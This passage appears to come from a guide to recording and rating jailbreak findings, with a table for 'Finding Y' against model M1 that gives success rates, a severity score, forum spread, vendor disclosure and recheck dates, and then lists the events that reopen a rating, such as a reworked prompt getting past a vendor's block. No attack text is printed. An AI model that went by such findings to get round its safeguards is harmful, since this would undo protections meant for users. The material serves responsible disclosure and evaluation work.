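| Entry | Finding Y on M1 |
|---|---|
| Unit | The template, with the posted text on file |
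| Versions | M1's exact release and filters, in free chat with no added system prompt |
| Tests | 72 requests in each of five domains, one try each |
| Judge | A program, with a person reading every answer it failed in D1 and D2 |
| Threshold | Above 75% of requests in a domain, fixed before testing |
| Result before the reading | 58 of 72 in D1 and 58 of 72 in D2 |
| Uncertainty | 70% to 88% in each, so neither clearly passes |
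| Score across all five models | 7.00 on 0DIN's formula, or 6.55 if the quality of answers is 45% |
| Capability gain | Not yet tested against other available tools |
| Spread | 30 copies in one forum thread |
| Graders | One from the vendor and one independent expert |
| Reported to | All four vendors, with the date for each |
| Next check | Within 7 days of any fix, and again after 30, 90 and 180 days |

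The record should also list the events that reopen the rating before the next check. For Y, the tester should reopen it if the vendor blocks Y, a reworked version gets past the block, a new release of M1 comes out, the judge turns out to have made more mistakes than expected, or a free model gives the same help. The tester should add each new rating below the old one without deleting anything. On day 37, the vendor can then see that the score from day 20 described the posted text and that a reworked version has since appeared.
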